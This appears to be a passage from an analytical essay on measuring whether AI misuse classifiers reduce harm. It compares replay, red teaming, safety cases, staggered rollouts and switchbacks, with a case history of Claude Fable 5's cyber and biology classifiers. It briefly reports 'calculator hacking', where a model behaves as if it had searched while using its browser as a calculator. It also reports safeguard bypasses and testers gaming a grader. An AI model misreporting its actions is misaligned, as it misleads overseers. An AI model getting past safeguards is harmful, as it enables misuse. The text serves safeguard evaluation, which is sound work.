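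The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again. The rates should have matched real traffic, but they didn't for the categories with the largest errors, so those errors came mainly from the replay environment. The researchers suspect that the software generating the replayed responses differed from the software serving users, and say they have since fixed this. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

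Replay should be easier for a classifier change than for a model change, because the model stays the same. If both classifiers allow a conversation, the developer can keep the original response. If only the new one blocks it, the developer can have the fallback model answer and check whether that answer still gives prohibited help. The original model has to write a new response only when the old classifier blocked a request that the new one would allow. Nobody outside the company receives these answers, so the developer can test a more permissive classifier without exposing the public to it. The developer can also try dozens of thresholds on the same conversations.

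Requests that involve tools are harder to replay because the answer depends on what the tools return. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools for coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. A judge model comparing real and imitated versions side by side mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitating model also had the original conversation, the code and records of past tool calls, the figure rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance. A developer replaying an attack on someone else's network would rarely have a copy of that network.

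Replay also leaves out people's reactions, because it stops after one response. The researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating further turns, but most of their categories concern the model's own conduct rather than users trying to defeat a safeguard. A developer could have a model simulate a blocked attacker, but would need data on real blocked attackers to check whether the simulation was accurate.

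### Red teaming and safety cases

Red teaming does test a classifier against people who adapt. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against Cunningham and colleagues' final system and found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to find. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design. The final system's rate is 73 percent lower, but if the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the final one would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time.

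The results also depend on who is attacking. For one intermediate design, nobody in the paid programme found a technique that drew fully detailed answers to all the test questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the highest-scoring testers mostly exploited the scoring method, for example by drawing out very long answers that happened to match many items on the grader's list. The prototype they attacked refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. The version behind the 0.38 percent figure faced only automated attacks, so the low refusal rate and the human test results come from different systems.

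A developer can turn such results into an estimate of harm by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one for a hypothetical developer. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and testers record how many they can get answered after a given amount of time. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds the time a banned person would need to get a new account. It then estimates how many novices would still persist.

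As a simplified example, suppose a novice needs 40 weeks to carry out an attack without AI and 10 weeks with an unprotected model. Getting past the old classifier adds 4 weeks, for a total of 14, and getting past the new one adds 10, for a total of 20. Experts estimate that 50 people a year would be willing to spend at least 14 weeks on the attack, 20 of them at least 20 weeks, and 5 of them at least 40. If everyone who spends enough time succeeds, there are 50 attacks a year with the old classifier, 20 with the new one and 5 without the model. Replacing the classifier would therefore prevent 30 attacks a year, and 15 of the remaining 20 would happen only because the model is available.

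This method can address harms far too rare for a switchback, and it accounts for people who give up. But the experts estimate how many give up, and testing the classifier doesn't check that estimate. If 45 people instead of 20 would spend 20 weeks on the attack, the new classifier would prevent only 5 attacks.

A safety case also aims for an upper limit on risk, because it has to justify a deployment. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the novices they stand in for, so that real attackers do no better than the estimate. The difference between two such limits is not an estimate of a classifier's effect. If the risk is at most 50 attacks with the old classifier and at most 20 with the new one, the true numbers could still be 10 and 15, which would mean that attacks rose. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) similarly argues that the company's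 safeguards meet a standard, not that one classifier leads to less misuse than another.

The developer in the example keeps testing after launch. It watches social media and black markets for new techniques, and commits to repairing the safeguards or restricting access before the estimated risk passes a threshold. Clymer and colleagues assume the developer needs a month to react, so it has to forecast the risk at least a month ahead.

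### Claude Fable 5 before and after its classifier changes

A before-and-after comparison of misuse reflects people's reactions to the new classifier, because everyone gets it and nobody can wait for the old one to return. The comparison also reflects the effects of anything else that changed, and the history of Claude Fable 5 shows how much else can change.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average and sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return on 1 July with a new cyber classifier, which blocks the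 reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The 99 percent figure covers one technique, not all misuse, and attackers who lose that technique may find another. Suppose completed misuse is 20 per 100,000 conversations and the technique accounts for 3 of those cases. Blocking it almost completely would lower the rate to about 17 if everyone who used it gave up, but would hardly change the rate if they all switched to another technique. In this case, the block may have prevented no harm even in the first few weeks. Anthropic says that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. It had also produced one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, but every model the company tested could reproduce that, including much weaker ones.

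The next change made a classifier more permissive. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology requests blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), the company rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent.

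This figure isn't a misuse rate either. Suppose the old classifier sent 1,000 biology conversations per million to the fallback model, including 5 misuse attempts, and the new one sends 150, an 85 percent reduction. If those 150 still include all 5 attempts, the change made the model more useful without making it less safe. If they include only one, four more attempts reach the stronger model. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful content and dual-use research, but does not report how often it misses them.

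A developer with a grader could calculate a misuse rate for the weeks before and after each change. For Fable 5, the comparison would still be hard to interpret because of everything else that happened.

| Date in 2026 | Classifier change | Other changes around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | New cyber classifier | Model returned after 19 days; new usage limits; programme for reporting jailbreaks; published list of what the cyber classifiers target |
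| 6–7 August | Narrower biology classifier | Fallback for biology requests is now Opus 5, not Opus 4.8 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with a wider cyber safety margin | More capable model; users may now look for vulnerabilities in source code |

Claude's self-assessments also began in June and could have lowered misuse by helping Anthropic find abusive accounts. The period before the July change lasted only three days, from launch to suspension, when many people were trying the model for the first time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the updated safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but a user who was blocked less often in September was also using a different model.

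The help page now covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 together. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, flagged requests for offensive cybersecurity techniques go to Opus 4.8, and flagged attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. A combined misuse rate for Fable would therefore mix results from classifiers whose flags have different consequences.

One remedy is to compare the change on Fable with the change on another model over the same weeks. Opus is an obvious choice because it has many of the same users, but it also receives the requests that Fable's classifiers flag. A stricter classifier on Fable would send more misuse attempts to Opus and could raise misuse there. The comparison would then exaggerate the stricter classifier's benefit.

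The suspension may be more useful for research than the classifier changes because it was abrupt, it applied to everyone, and its date did not depend on the amount of misuse that week. Anthropic could check whether accounts that had attempted misuse on Fable made more attempts on Opus between 12 June and 1 July than similar accounts that had never used Fable. That would be evidence about displacement between models, although it would come from people who had used Fable for only three days.

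### Launching in one place at a time

The biology update was also a staggered rollout. It reached Anthropic's own apps and developer platform on 6 August and was due to reach the versions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds later. Until then, those clouds could serve as a comparison group.

Suppose a developer changes a fraud classifier on its own platforms before changing it on the clouds. Completed fraud per 100,000 conversations rises from 20 to 26 on its own platforms and from 30 to 32 on the clouds, which still have the old version. If fraud would have risen by 2 everywhere without the change, the new classifier raised it by 4. A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the increase as 6.

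The estimate assumes that fraud would otherwise have changed by the same amount on every platform, and that fraudsters don't move between them. But companies that buy AI through a cloud provider differ from people who use a chat app, and a scam that spreads among app users may never reach those companies. With only four or five platforms, such differences may not average out.

A developer could improve the design with little extra work by dividing the service into 20 regions and rolling out the new classifier to them in random order. Attackers couldn't wait for the old classifier to return, because no region would switch back to it. However, the comparison ends when the last region changes, so a two-week rollout can't measure what attackers learn over two months.

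### Which method answers which question

| Method | What would the new classifier block? | How hard is it to get past? | How do people respond in the first few days? | How much does misuse change over months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Yes | No | No | No |
| Replay | Yes, including what newly allowed requests would obtain | No | No | No |
| Red teaming with a safety case | No | Yes, for the testers | Only by assumption | Only by assumption |
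| Before-and-after comparison | No | No | Mixed with other changes | Mixed with other changes |
| Staggered rollout in random order | No | No | Yes, if few people move between clusters | Only if the rollout takes months |
| Switchback | No | No | Yes, if carryover and displacement are small | No |

Only the last two methods can measure people's reactions separately from other events, and only a switchback can repeat the comparison many times in the same clusters. A developer could therefore reserve the switchback for measuring those reactions and use the other methods for everything else.

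The developer of a new fraud classifier would start with red teaming and stop there if testers got past the new version much faster than the old one. Otherwise, it would run the new classifier silently for two weeks, replay the conversations that only the old one had blocked, and calculate the effect assuming that nobody changes their behaviour. If that effect is −8 per 100,000 conversations and the new classifier blocks no more honest users than the old one, the developer should launch it without a switchback, because the old version would be better only if people's reactions cancelled the entire benefit.

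The decision is closer if the new classifier also blocks 1,000 more honest conversations per million. The developer might accept that to prevent 8 cases of fraud per 100,000 but not to prevent 3, so it now needs to know how many of the people blocked from committing fraud will find another way to do it.

A developer can partly determine whether a new classifier prevents misuse or only delays it by launching the classifier in a few regions and following the accounts whose requests it blocks but the old version would have allowed. If 40 percent of the people blocked obtain the same help within a week anyway, the new version has only delayed those people. But this method misses anyone who succeeds from an account the developer hasn't linked to them, and it doesn't count the later requests that discouraged people never make.

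A switchback includes both of these in the overall misuse rate, as long as they happen before the next switch. The developer would randomly choose one classifier for the whole service every three days, keep both classifiers frozen, and have the idle one score conversations throughout without acting on them. If the idle classifier's scores still predict a change of −8 cases and the switchback measures −3, people's reactions have cancelled 5 of the 8 cases. Because of carryover, the true loss could be greater than 5 if attackers postpone requests, or smaller if bans last beyond the new classifier's periods.

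Even this limited use takes a long time. If misuse rates vary between periods with a standard deviation of 6 per 100,000, detecting a difference of 5 per 100,000 takes about 45 periods, or four and a half months. The developer would have to leave both classifiers unchanged for that long while attackers studied them. For many classifier changes, a staggered launch in random order would be more sensible, with the old classifier still scoring requests afterwards but not blocking them. If the misuse that gets past the new classifier increasingly consists of requests the old one would have stopped, attackers are learning to get around the new one, and the developer should retrain it.
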